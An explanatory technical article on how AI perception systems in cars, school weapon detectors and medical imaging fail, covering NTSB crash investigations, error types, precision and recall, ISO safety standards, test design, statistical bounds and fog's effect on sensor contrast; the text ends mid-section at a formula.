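# Errors in AI perception systems: the effects of light, movement and obstruction, the reading of context, and the cost of mistakes

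## What a perception system does and how it goes wrong

An AI perception system consists of sensors and software that turns their signals into statements about the world, such as that there is a pedestrian ahead, a gun in a hand, or a diseased retina. A machine or a person then acts on the statement. On March 3, 2024, at 3:16 a.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in its lane, and two people died. The Ford's camera had detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, and automatic braking requires a 5.

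The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the figures come from its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). NTSB named the driver as the probable cause. She was drunk, probably busy with her phone and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford's system requires a driver to supervise it, and she was not doing so. Still, the car had a camera and a radar, and it did not brake. To find out why, one has to know at which step the information that a stopped car was ahead was lost, because a fault in the lens and a fault in the braking rule need different repairs.

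### From light to action

A camera behind a windscreen forms an image when light bounces off an object, passes through the air and the glass, and lands on a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Fog, dirt or a lorry in between can block that light, and no later step can recover the missing information. Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that the robotaxi company recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars.

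The next step is exposure, in which the chip collects light for a fraction of a second and converts it into numbers. Too much light saturates the cells, so a white van against a low sun blends into the background. If there is too little light, the camera either collects for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplifies the signal, which adds grain.

The numbers go into a neural network, a program whose millions of internal weights come from training on labelled images. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The list is long and full of near-duplicates, so the software drops boxes below a confidence cut-off and, where several overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest confidence. Either step can delete a real object. For example, when a child is half hidden behind an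 adult, the software may keep the adult's box and drop the child's.

The Ford saved a picture one second before the Philadelphia crash. It shows a vehicle about 100 feet ahead in the lane and what looks like a person standing beside it. The signals that monitor the camera for blockage were normal, so light reached the camera and the fault occurred later in the system. The published data don't show whether the network detected nothing or a later step discarded a detection.

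A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving. Tracking software therefore links the boxes from frame to frame and works out where each object is heading, and prediction software extends that path into the next few seconds. Both steps failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The case is old, and Uber later changed the software, but NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) prints the sensor log almost moment by moment.

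Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, which was plenty. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, flipped between those two several times, and went on to bicycle, "other" and bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Every new label wiped out her tracking history. An object without a history and with the label "other" counted as standing still, and a "vehicle" in the next lane counted as staying in that lane, so for more than four seconds the predicted path kept her out of the car's way. (Uber's later version keeps the history when the label changes.)

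The last step is action. In the Tempe crash, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

A car can also perceive a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly, and a test that scores only detection would miss that failure. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in the spring of 2026 because on faster roads they might detect standing water, slow down and then fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

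### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. Its images can be used to read signs and traffic signals, but a single camera does not measure distance directly, and it needs an outside source of light. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It gives distance and, above all, speed, and it works in darkness and in most weather. Its picture is coarse, however, and an overpass or a bridge abutment can return an echo much like that of a stopped car. NTSB explains that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar has detected it. Lidar times pulses of laser light to build a cloud of points that gives accurate shapes and distances but no colour. Fog and smoke scatter the pulses. A thermal camera registers the heat that surfaces give off, so a person stands out on a cold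 night without any lamp. The contrast fades against a road near body temperature, and the camera cannot be mounted behind the windscreen because ordinary glass blocks the radiation. The sensors also differ in range. On the Uber car of 2018, the lidar reached a little over 100 metres all round, while the radar reached 180 metres in a beam 20 degrees wide, or 65 metres across 90 degrees.

Most vehicles combine data from several sensors, which engineers call fusion. Fusion helps when one sensor is weak where another is strong, but it creates a problem when their readings conflict. In Philadelphia, the late detection was most likely based on radar alone, and without confirmation from the camera, the software did not command braking.

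### Five kinds of error

A *miss*, which statisticians call a false negative, occurs when something relevant is present and the system does not report it. The Ford's failure to report the Elantra was a miss. In medical imaging, a miss would be a screening program passing a bleeding retina as healthy. The weapon-detection example is harder to classify. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old while gun-detection software from the company Omnilert was running on the school's cameras. The company confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. No test of the network would have found that fault, because the network never received a picture of the gun. It was still a miss for the people in the cafeteria, and a count of misses that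 leaves out areas without coverage makes the product look more reliable than it is.

A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of something relevant that is not there. For example, a car may brake for an overpass, or a system may report a speck of dust on the lens as a lesion. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* covers a case in which a false alarm over a bag of Doritos brought police with drawn guns to a high school.

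A *wrong class* error occurs when the system finds an object but mislabels it. Tempe is the driving example, and a harmless mole labelled as melanoma would be a medical one. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that ZeroEyes software mistook a clarinet for a firearm at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown, although the company's analysts are supposed to check every alert before it goes out. In a system that reports only guns, a wrong class and a false alarm look identical in the statistics, but they need different fixes. More training pictures of clarinets may stop the system from mistaking them for guns, but will not prevent false alarms caused by reflections in a window.

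*Wrong position* is easy to overlook because the label is correct. A one-degree error in bearing shifts an object by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. That is roughly half a lane, enough to make a parked car appear to be in the road or a stopped car appear to be on the shoulder. A gun detector can draw its box around the wrong student in a crowd. If a tumour outline is off by one centimetre, radiation reaches healthy tissue.

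In a *context error*, the system recognises the objects but misreads the situation. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and sent a question to a remote assistant: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The human assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the preliminary federal findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in 2025, and by November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether that recall had worked, as reported by Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Context errors can occur in other systems too. A gun detector may correctly detect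 a school police officer's holstered pistol but treat it as a sign of an attack, and a radiology program may find a shadow on a lung but not recognise it as a scar from last year's operation.

### Precision, recall and the alarm threshold

Two ratios summarise misses and false alarms. *Recall* is the share of the things present that the system reports, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. Suppose a gun detector runs on 1,000 test clips, 100 of which show a gun. The counts below are invented to illustrate the two ratios.

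| Alarm threshold | Guns reported | Guns missed | False alarms | Harmless clips passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90/100 = 90% | 90/135 = 67% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 895 | 70/100 = 70% | 70/75 = 93% |

The alarm threshold is the confidence above which the system acts. Both rows describe the same network on the same clips. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 40 false alarms but adds 20 missed guns. A vendor who quotes only the 93% or only the 90% has told the buyer very little, and one who quotes the lower row's precision with the upper row's recall is combining figures that the system does not achieve together. Which row is better depends on how serious each error is, and "Weighing a miss against a false alarm" gives a formula for comparing them. The threshold has a plain meaning only if detections with a confidence of 0.8 are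 correct about 80% of the time, a property engineers call calibration.

Ford's car makes the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Its collision warning needs less certainty than its emergency brake, since a needless chime annoys the driver but a needless emergency stop may cause a crash behind. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a detected vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this because the car might otherwise brake for signs and overpasses. Ford thus accepts every miss of this kind to avoid the corresponding false alarms. That may be defensible, but the owner's manual does not spell it out, so the driver, whom the misses put at risk, has no way of knowing about them.

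In one respect, the table makes the detector look better than it would in a school, because a tenth of the clips show a gun and guns are far rarer in any school. Baltimore's city high schools use walk-through scanners from the company Evolv, and although these aren't cameras, their alerts can be counted in the same way. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports 14,000 entries each morning, of which roughly 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all of them for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapon in one school year and a single BB gun in the next, up to the time of the report. Precision is therefore close to zero. Recall is unknown because nobody has counted the weapons that went through without an alert, if there were any.

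### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images

A network learns from a particular distribution of images, meaning the kinds of scene in its training set and how often each occurs. When it is then used on a different distribution, such as snow after training on Californian summer scenes, or images from a new make of retinal camera, engineers call the change distribution shift. The network often fails to lower its confidence as the images become less like its training images, because of how it computes that confidence.

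Training adjusts the weights until the right class gets the highest score on the training images. Ordinary training does not penalize high scores on other images. A final formula turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. The gap measures how far an image lies from the boundary between the classes, not whether it resembles anything in the training set.

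*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 1 as an input is scaled up, moving it far from the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor t, it eventually stays within one region, where the scores are tVx + a. The gap between the top two scores then almost always grows linearly with t, which drives the confidence up.

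*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot produce arbitrarily high confidence. Hein and his co-authors trained networks to give low confidence far from the data, with little loss on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score provably exceeds the others far from the data. The 2018 proof does not directly apply to the many newer networks that use smoother units or rescale their signals between layers. These findings do not resolve the case that matters most on a road, which is a familiar street at dusk in the rain. That image is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense, so the guarantees for distant inputs do not cover it, but it is different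 enough for the boundary to be in the wrong place.

Detectors also learn to treat everything without a label as background, so they may draw no box at all around an object unlike any in the training set, such as an overturned lorry seen from below. Without a box, there is no low confidence score to notice, and lowering the alarm threshold does not make the object appear. Testers can find such misses only with recordings from the relevant conditions, in which a person has marked what was there.

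## Stating the conditions, the distance and the number of trials

Nobody can test the claim that a pedestrian detector "works in normal conditions", because it doesn't define "normal" or "works". A testable version might be that the system reports more than 99% of adults standing in the lane while the car is still at least 124 metres away. This would apply on dry and wet roads, in daylight and on unlit roads at night, at speeds up to 100 km/h, and with up to half of the adult's body hidden. The figures are only an example, but a tester can set up or measure each of them, and a bad enough result would disprove the claim. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a system that reported a pedestrian everywhere would pass.

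Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, rewrite a requirement in this way for a hands-free driving feature. The original requires the car to use several kinds of sensor to make sure it is on a suitable road. The rewritten version sets numerical limits, such as at least 99% correct classifications by day and night, at most one false classification in ten hours, and accuracy that differs by no more than 2% between town and countryside or between dry and wet roads. The numbers are illustrative, but two of them show why a requirement must also define what is being counted. The software computes a confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each of those is a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the other limit allows one. The two limits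 are consistent only if one applies to readings and the other to episodes, in which case the requirement must also define an episode.

### Listing weaknesses and what sets them off

The car industry's method for choosing the conditions comes from *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken cable or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous without any such fault, because of what their designers left out or what their sensors can't do. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, followed a design that left out people crossing away from a crosswalk.

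The analysis lists the system's weaknesses and the triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that set those weaknesses off. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness has no effect on a straight road, so a test there would not reveal it. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, which the radar detects late.

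Some conditions both delay detection and lengthen the distance a car needs to stop. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025) considers a car with lidar that meets a cyclist and an oncoming truck on a country road in rain and patchy fog. Fog adds noise to the lidar's points, and the network was trained on too few foggy scenes, so the car detects the cyclist later. But it needs to detect him earlier because the wet road lengthens its braking distance.

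A report should also state the intensity at which a suspected triggering condition starts to reduce performance. Testers can run the same scenario with and without the condition and raise its intensity until performance drops, which is the approach in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023). "Works in rain" omits how heavy the rain must be before the system starts to fail, which may happen somewhere between a light drizzle and a cloudburst.

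ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know them and whether the system handles them safely. The purpose of the work is to shrink the two unsafe groups, known and unknown.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep the evidence and repeat the test after changes | Improve the design, restrict its use or hand control to the driver, then test again |
| **Unknown** | No action possible until someone finds them | Search by long-term driving, varied tests and monitoring after release |

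Engineers can address a known hazard by, for example, fitting a wider radar or forbidding the feature above a certain speed in fog. Unknown hazards are harder because nobody can list them. Developers can deal with each one once it turns up on the road, but testers never learn how many are left. The best testers can do is put a statistical bound on how often unknown hazards cause trouble, which is why the number of trials matters so much.

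For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance figures for each component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for being vague about how to do this. Someone testing only the camera software may therefore have no agreed pass mark.

### Requirements on data and models

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both older standards to vehicle systems that use AI, covering the model and the data behind it. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, and requirements for the dataset from those for the component. They check the dataset for gaps, test the model alone and inside the larger system, and keep monitoring it after release. The document sets no detailed pass marks because,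 according to ISO, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. Two manufacturers can therefore follow it and arrive at very different numbers.

The quality of those numbers depends on how carefully the manufacturer writes them. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, explain two of the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 expects of a dataset. It must be complete, so it needs night scenes if the car will drive at night, and its training and test portions must be independent. They also give sample requirements, one of which is that the real-world test set contain at least 2,200 frames. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces that many in under four minutes, so a single short drive would satisfy it. Another requirement admits only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. That limit is clear and easy to check, but even a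 perfect score on such a dataset would not show whether the system can detect a child when only the head is visible above a parked car's bonnet.

### The distance at which detection still helps

A detection is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. For a car approaching a stationary object, the distance it needs has two parts. During the reaction time t, the car continues at its speed v and covers vt. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so it averages v/2, and stopping takes v/a seconds. The braking distance is the product of the two, v²/(2a), and the stopping distance is

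d = vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) covers 27.8 metres during a one-second reaction time, before braking begins. Firm braking on a dry road at 6 m/s² adds 64.3 metres, for a total of about 92 metres. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s² adds 96.5 metres, for a total of about 124 metres.

| Speed | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 38 m |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 124 m |
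| 130 km/h | 145 m | 199 m |

The reaction time runs from the moment the hazard becomes detectable to the moment the car begins to slow. It includes the time needed to take enough frames to confirm the object, decide, and build up brake pressure. It also includes Uber's one-second suppression of braking, in which a car at 39 mph travels about 17 metres. Sensor range also sets a limit. The Uber car's lidar range of just over 100 metres is longer than the stopping distance from 100 km/h on a dry road, but shorter than on a wet one.

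Under the formula's dry-road assumptions, the Ford in the Philadelphia crash needed roughly 119 metres to stop from 72 mph, but only about 13 metres remained when its software registered the stationary car. Braking in response to the radar's late detection could hardly have slowed the Ford, so the useful fix is to detect the stationary car sooner.

A car that detects a pedestrian slightly too late can still hit her at considerable speed, because a car braking at a constant rate still has half its initial speed when a quarter of the braking distance remains. If the car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road detects the pedestrian at 80 metres instead of the required 92, it hits her at about 43 km/h. The average detection distance does not show how often detection comes too late, so testers should also report the share of approaches in which it did.

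Test results for a fixed camera that detects guns in a school corridor need to include the distance to the gun. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the lens takes in 90 degrees, the picture spans 20 metres at a distance of 10 metres. A 20-centimetre pistol held side-on then covers about 19 pixels, and at 20 metres it covers about 10. A vendor who has tested with guns only at 5 metres has not shown that the system works at the far end of the corridor.

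### How conditions multiply

Light, weather, speed, obstruction and type of object all affect detection, and they can occur in any combination. If each has four values (for light, these could be day, low sun, lit street and unlit road), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each combination needs many trials, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

Testers can start from easy conditions and change one thing at a time. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) adds a single triggering condition in its first round because that makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. Its example takes 16 tests, one for the easy case and three for each of the five factors. But none of these tests combines two difficult values, so a detector that passes the rain tests and the darkness tests may still fail on a rainy night.

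Pairwise covering designs are meant for this problem. They arrange the tests so that every value of each factor meets every value of every other factor at least once. A reduced case with two values per factor shows the principle. Eight combinations are possible, and four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | In full view |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Half hidden |
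| 3 | Night | Dry | Half hidden |
| 4 | Night | Rain | In full view |

The trials combine night with rain, night with a half-hidden pedestrian, and rain with a half-hidden pedestrian. None includes all three conditions, although that is probably the case a tester would worry about most.

For the full example with five factors, a pairwise design also needs 16 tests. These cover all 160 pairs of values, whereas changing one factor at a time covers 70. But they cover only a quarter of the 640 possible triples, so a failure that requires darkness, a wet road and dark clothing together will most likely go unnoticed. Covering every triple takes 64 tests. A sensible compromise is to run the pairwise set and add by hand the triples that seem likely to cause failures, based on past crashes or the list of weaknesses. When a pairwise test fails, the tester changes its conditions back one by one to find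 the cause. None of these designs covers values between the chosen ones, so a system that passes at 50 and 100 km/h could still fail at 80.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the system misses a pedestrian with probability p on each approach, and that the approaches are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

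(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a car makes 300 independent approaches and misses nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. A system that really missed 1% of pedestrians would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing nobody in 300 approaches, so the tester can't rule out any lower rate. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes roughly 475 approaches in total with no second miss. If the developers repair the software after the miss, the count for the new version starts at zero unless they can show that the change leaves the earlier results valid.

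The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 300 clean approaches are spread evenly over the 16 pairwise tests, each test gets about 19. The average miss rate over the 16 is then below 1% at the stated confidence, but the bound for any one test, such as the unlit road in fog, is about 15%. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every test would take 300 clean approaches per test, or 4,800 in total. Vendors tend to quote the pooled figure, so buyers who will use the system mostly at night should ask for the night results separately.

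### Why video frames are not trials

A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 300 frames during a ten-second approach. If the system finds the pedestrian in all of them, putting n = 300 into the formula gives a bound of 1%, which is too low because every frame shows the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. If her coat had matched the background, the system would probably have missed her in most of the frames. In the extreme case where the frames all succeed or fail together, they count as one trial, and one trial without a miss rules out only miss rates above 95%.

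Real frames fall between these extremes. For m frames per recording with a correlation ρ between their results, a common approximation divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 recordings of 300 frames each, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 30,000 frames to the equivalent of about 970 independent ones. The tester cannot estimate ρ from a run without failures, because all the results are the same. It is safer to count recordings, which gives n = 100 and a bound of 3%.

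The result of a test can depend on whether frames or recordings are counted as trials. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used lidar detectors made of several separately trained networks and rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition so that wrong detections stayed below a set share of those accepted, then applied it unchanged in another, for example from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. The recordings came from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving data. Counting each frame as a trial, they found violations of limits fixed in advance after moves to far distance, to rain and between two separately trained detectors. But frames from the same recording are not independent, so the trials should be recordings. With recordings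 as trials, neither collection had enough data to show that any of the target limits was met, or to show a violation after a move.

So even these widely used research datasets are too small to answer the question, at least with this detector and this test. The frame counts are still a reason for concern. In rain, a standard score for how well the uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections did not fall, so a tester watching only that score would have seen no problem. When a threshold stayed within the limit after a move, it generally rejected most of the correct detections, which for a car means discarding real vehicles.

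Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues list splitting one video between training and test data as a common mistake. Because frames from the same video resemble each other, the network is tested on pictures almost identical to ones it has trained on, and its score shows how well it has memorized that street. Each recording, and preferably each location, should appear in only the training data or only the test data.

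### Where the trials come from

Driving on roads is the best way to find unknown hazards because it includes real light, real dirt and events that nobody thought to plan, but it is slow. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues use an example limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 million kilometres without an event. Twenty cars averaging 50 km/h for eight hours a day would need about 375 days.

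*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs ISO 21448's example calculation for automatic emergency braking. The calculation concerns false alarms, which a test fleet can record on any journey, and it also assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. Misses are harder to count this way because a fleet rarely meets a person standing in its lane. For more automated cars, the same kind of calculation gives distances that are not feasible to drive. The paper quotes a draft ISO document under which a similar amount of road testing "seems appropriate" for level 3 cars, which drive without constant supervision, as for level 2 cars, which a driver must watch. That seems to reflect what manufacturers can afford more than the statistics.

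On a test track, a tester can put a dummy in the lane at a measured distance and repeat the approach as often as the budget allows. This is the most direct check of the stopping-distance requirement, but repetition raises the problem of independence again. Three hundred runs past one dummy on one afternoon show that the result is repeatable under those conditions, but not that it would hold with different clothing, different tarmac or the sun in another position.

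In simulation, a program computes what the sensors would receive, so all 1,024 combinations can run overnight. Simulation is good at finding unexpected combinations of the effects its programmers included, but it won't reveal the effect of salt on the windscreen if nobody modelled salt. By the rule of three, a million simulated approaches without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 in a million, but only for the simulator. Any difference between simulated and real images remains however many approaches the tester adds.

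Generated video comes from networks, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, that have learned from recordings to produce new scenes. The images can look more natural than those of a conventional simulator and still have incorrect distances or shadows. The generator may be least accurate in conditions that are rare in the recordings. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues propose adding synthetic scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data and treating the results as objective evidence of safety in extreme conditions. Treating the results this way goes too far unless someone has also shown that the detector reacts to synthetic shadows as it does to real ones.

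Recent evidence gives little reason to assume that results from simulation will hold on the road. Betschinske and colleagues assessed the known ways of reducing road testing and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every one, and no alternative that could fully replace it. The supplier Continental funded the work and would presumably welcome cheaper testing, so the conclusion runs against its interest. Patel and Jung did not measure the step from simulation to reality, but they found that limits failed when they moved a threshold between two real datasets, each with its own sensor and its own trained detector. A tester therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen in a simulator will hold on the road.

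Running the same scenarios on a track and in a simulator, then comparing the results one by one, shows whether simulated runs can count as trials. Matching average miss rates are not enough. For example, a system might have misses in ten of 100 scenarios on the track and in ten of the same 100 in the simulator. If only two scenarios produced misses in both, the simulator reproduced two of the ten real failures and added eight that didn't happen on the track. Such a simulator can still suggest scenarios for the track, where a false lead takes an afternoon to check, but its runs without misses don't belong in n, the number of trials.

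## Testing in darkness, glare, fog and rain

A test should distinguish misses caused by low contrast in the image from misses caused by the network. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road needs 92 metres to stop. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian at that distance keeps only about 6% of her contrast with the background, so the remedy for a miss may be a lower speed rather than a better network. In other bad conditions, the image shows the pedestrian clearly enough but the network fails to recognise her, and more training may fix that.

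### What each condition does to the light

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number reaching a camera cell varies at random. If a cell collects N photons on average, a single reading will typically be off by about √N. Suppose that in daylight a cell aimed at the road collects 10,000 photons and one aimed at a pedestrian's coat collects 8,000. The difference is 2,000, which is about 15 times the noise in it, √(10,000 + 8,000) or about 134. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80. The difference is then 20, only 1.5 times the noise of about 13, so the coat is much harder to tell from the road.

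Brightening a dark image afterwards amplifies the noise as much as the difference between a figure and its background. Averaging over many sensor cells reduces the noise, so a large, close figure is easier to detect in the dark than a small, distant one. On an unlit road, the distant figure also receives less light because a headlamp's beam spreads out. A pedestrian at 80 metres receives roughly a quarter of the light she would at 40.

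Low sun saturates the cells of the camera's sensor. It also causes flare, which is stray light that bounces between the lens elements or scatters off dust on the windscreen and spreads across the sensor. Flare can reduce the contrast of a pedestrian who is far from the sun in the image. It gets worse as the windscreen gets dirtier, so a glare test with a freshly cleaned windscreen is too easy.

A camera approaching a tunnel sees very bright and very dark areas in the same picture. Its dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one exposure. The ratio in natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1, according to *Smart Cameras* (2020). If a camera can record only 1,000 to 1, an exposure that suits the daylight makes a stopped car inside the tunnel indistinguishable from noise, and one that suits the tunnel saturates everything outside it. Cameras adjust their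 exposure automatically, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each second of adjustment. The tester has to drive into the tunnel, because a photograph taken at the entrance would not show the delay.

Raindrops are larger and far fewer than fog droplets, so rain usually reduces contrast less than fog does over the same distance. But drops on the windscreen bend light, lorries throw up spray, and wet roads reflect lights at night. A wet road also increases the stopping distance, to about 124 metres at 100 km/h.

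### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into it. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used the standard equation for both effects to add fog to street photographs:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here I is the brightness that the camera records, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, and t the share of the object's light that gets through over the distance d. The coefficient β describes how thick the fog is. For an object against the foggy horizon, the background has the brightness A at any distance. The difference between object and background is then (J − A)·t, so the contrast shrinks in proportion to t:

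C = C₀·exp(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Visibility V is usually the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives βV = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so V ≈ 3/β. A visibility of 100 metres therefore means β = 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, exp(−1.5) leaves about 22% of the contrast, and at 92 metres exp(−2.76) leaves about 6%.

The simulated driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026) contains the same scenes in clear air and at visibilities of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. The table gives the equation's results for each of those fogs and, for comparison, for a visibility of 1,000 metres, the official threshold for fog.

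| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | At 92 m | At 124 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 86% | 76% | 69% | 74% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Lidar loses more because its pulse crosses the fog twice, which doubles the exponent. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes. In *FogDrive*'s model, if a droplet's echo is stronger than the weakened echo from a real object, it replaces the object's point with one closer to the car. Thick fog can therefore make lidar miss a real object and report a false one at the same time. Radio waves pass through fog with little loss, which is one reason for the dispute over cars that drive with cameras alone (see "Noticing poor sight and falling back safely").

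The contrast figures are too high for a pedestrian seen against the road. If the road is half as bright as the fog, the fog brightens the road as well as reducing the difference in brightness between it and the pedestrian, so the contrast at 50 metres falls to about 13% of its clear-air value instead of 22%. At night the car's headlamps light the droplets in front of it, and their light has to travel to an object and back, as lidar's does. Light from a tail lamp travels only one way, but it also spreads out. By the formula in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), moving the lamp from 50 to 100 metres away in the 100-metre fog cuts the light reaching the camera to about 6% of what it was.

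A test report must also give its definition of visibility. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses a threshold of 2%, which gives V = 3.912/β. The fog with β = 0.03 then has a visibility of 130 metres instead of 100. If a supplier tests at "100 metres" under one definition and a buyer assumes the other, the buyer will misjudge how dense the test fog was.

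### Running the test

The tester first fixes the place, the dummy and its clothing, the speed, the headlamp setting, the software version and the state of the windscreen, so that only the condition under study changes. A meter at the dummy measures light in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. For fog, the tester uses an instrument that measures how much light gets through.

The tester then changes the condition in steps. Halving the light level or visibility each time works well because it covers a wide range in few steps, for example 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 lux and then no street lighting, or visibilities of 400, 200, 100 and 50 metres. The order should be random, because if the tester works from light to dark over one evening, the road also cools and dew settles on the lens, and those changes may affect the result.

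On each approach, the tester records the distance from which the system detects the dummy continuously until the car arrives. If the system detects the dummy at 110 metres, loses it, and detects it again from 60 metres onward, the tester records 60, because the car would have had no stable detection to brake on before then. Some runs at every step should have no dummy, because a system can maintain its detection distance in fog by accepting weaker evidence, and the extra false alarms would go unnoticed without empty runs.

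Plotting these distances against severity, with the stopping distance as a horizontal line, shows where the system's safe range ends. For fog there is also a curve to compare them with. If a detector needs a contrast of at least C_min, the equation above gives

d = (V/3)·ln(C₀/C_min).

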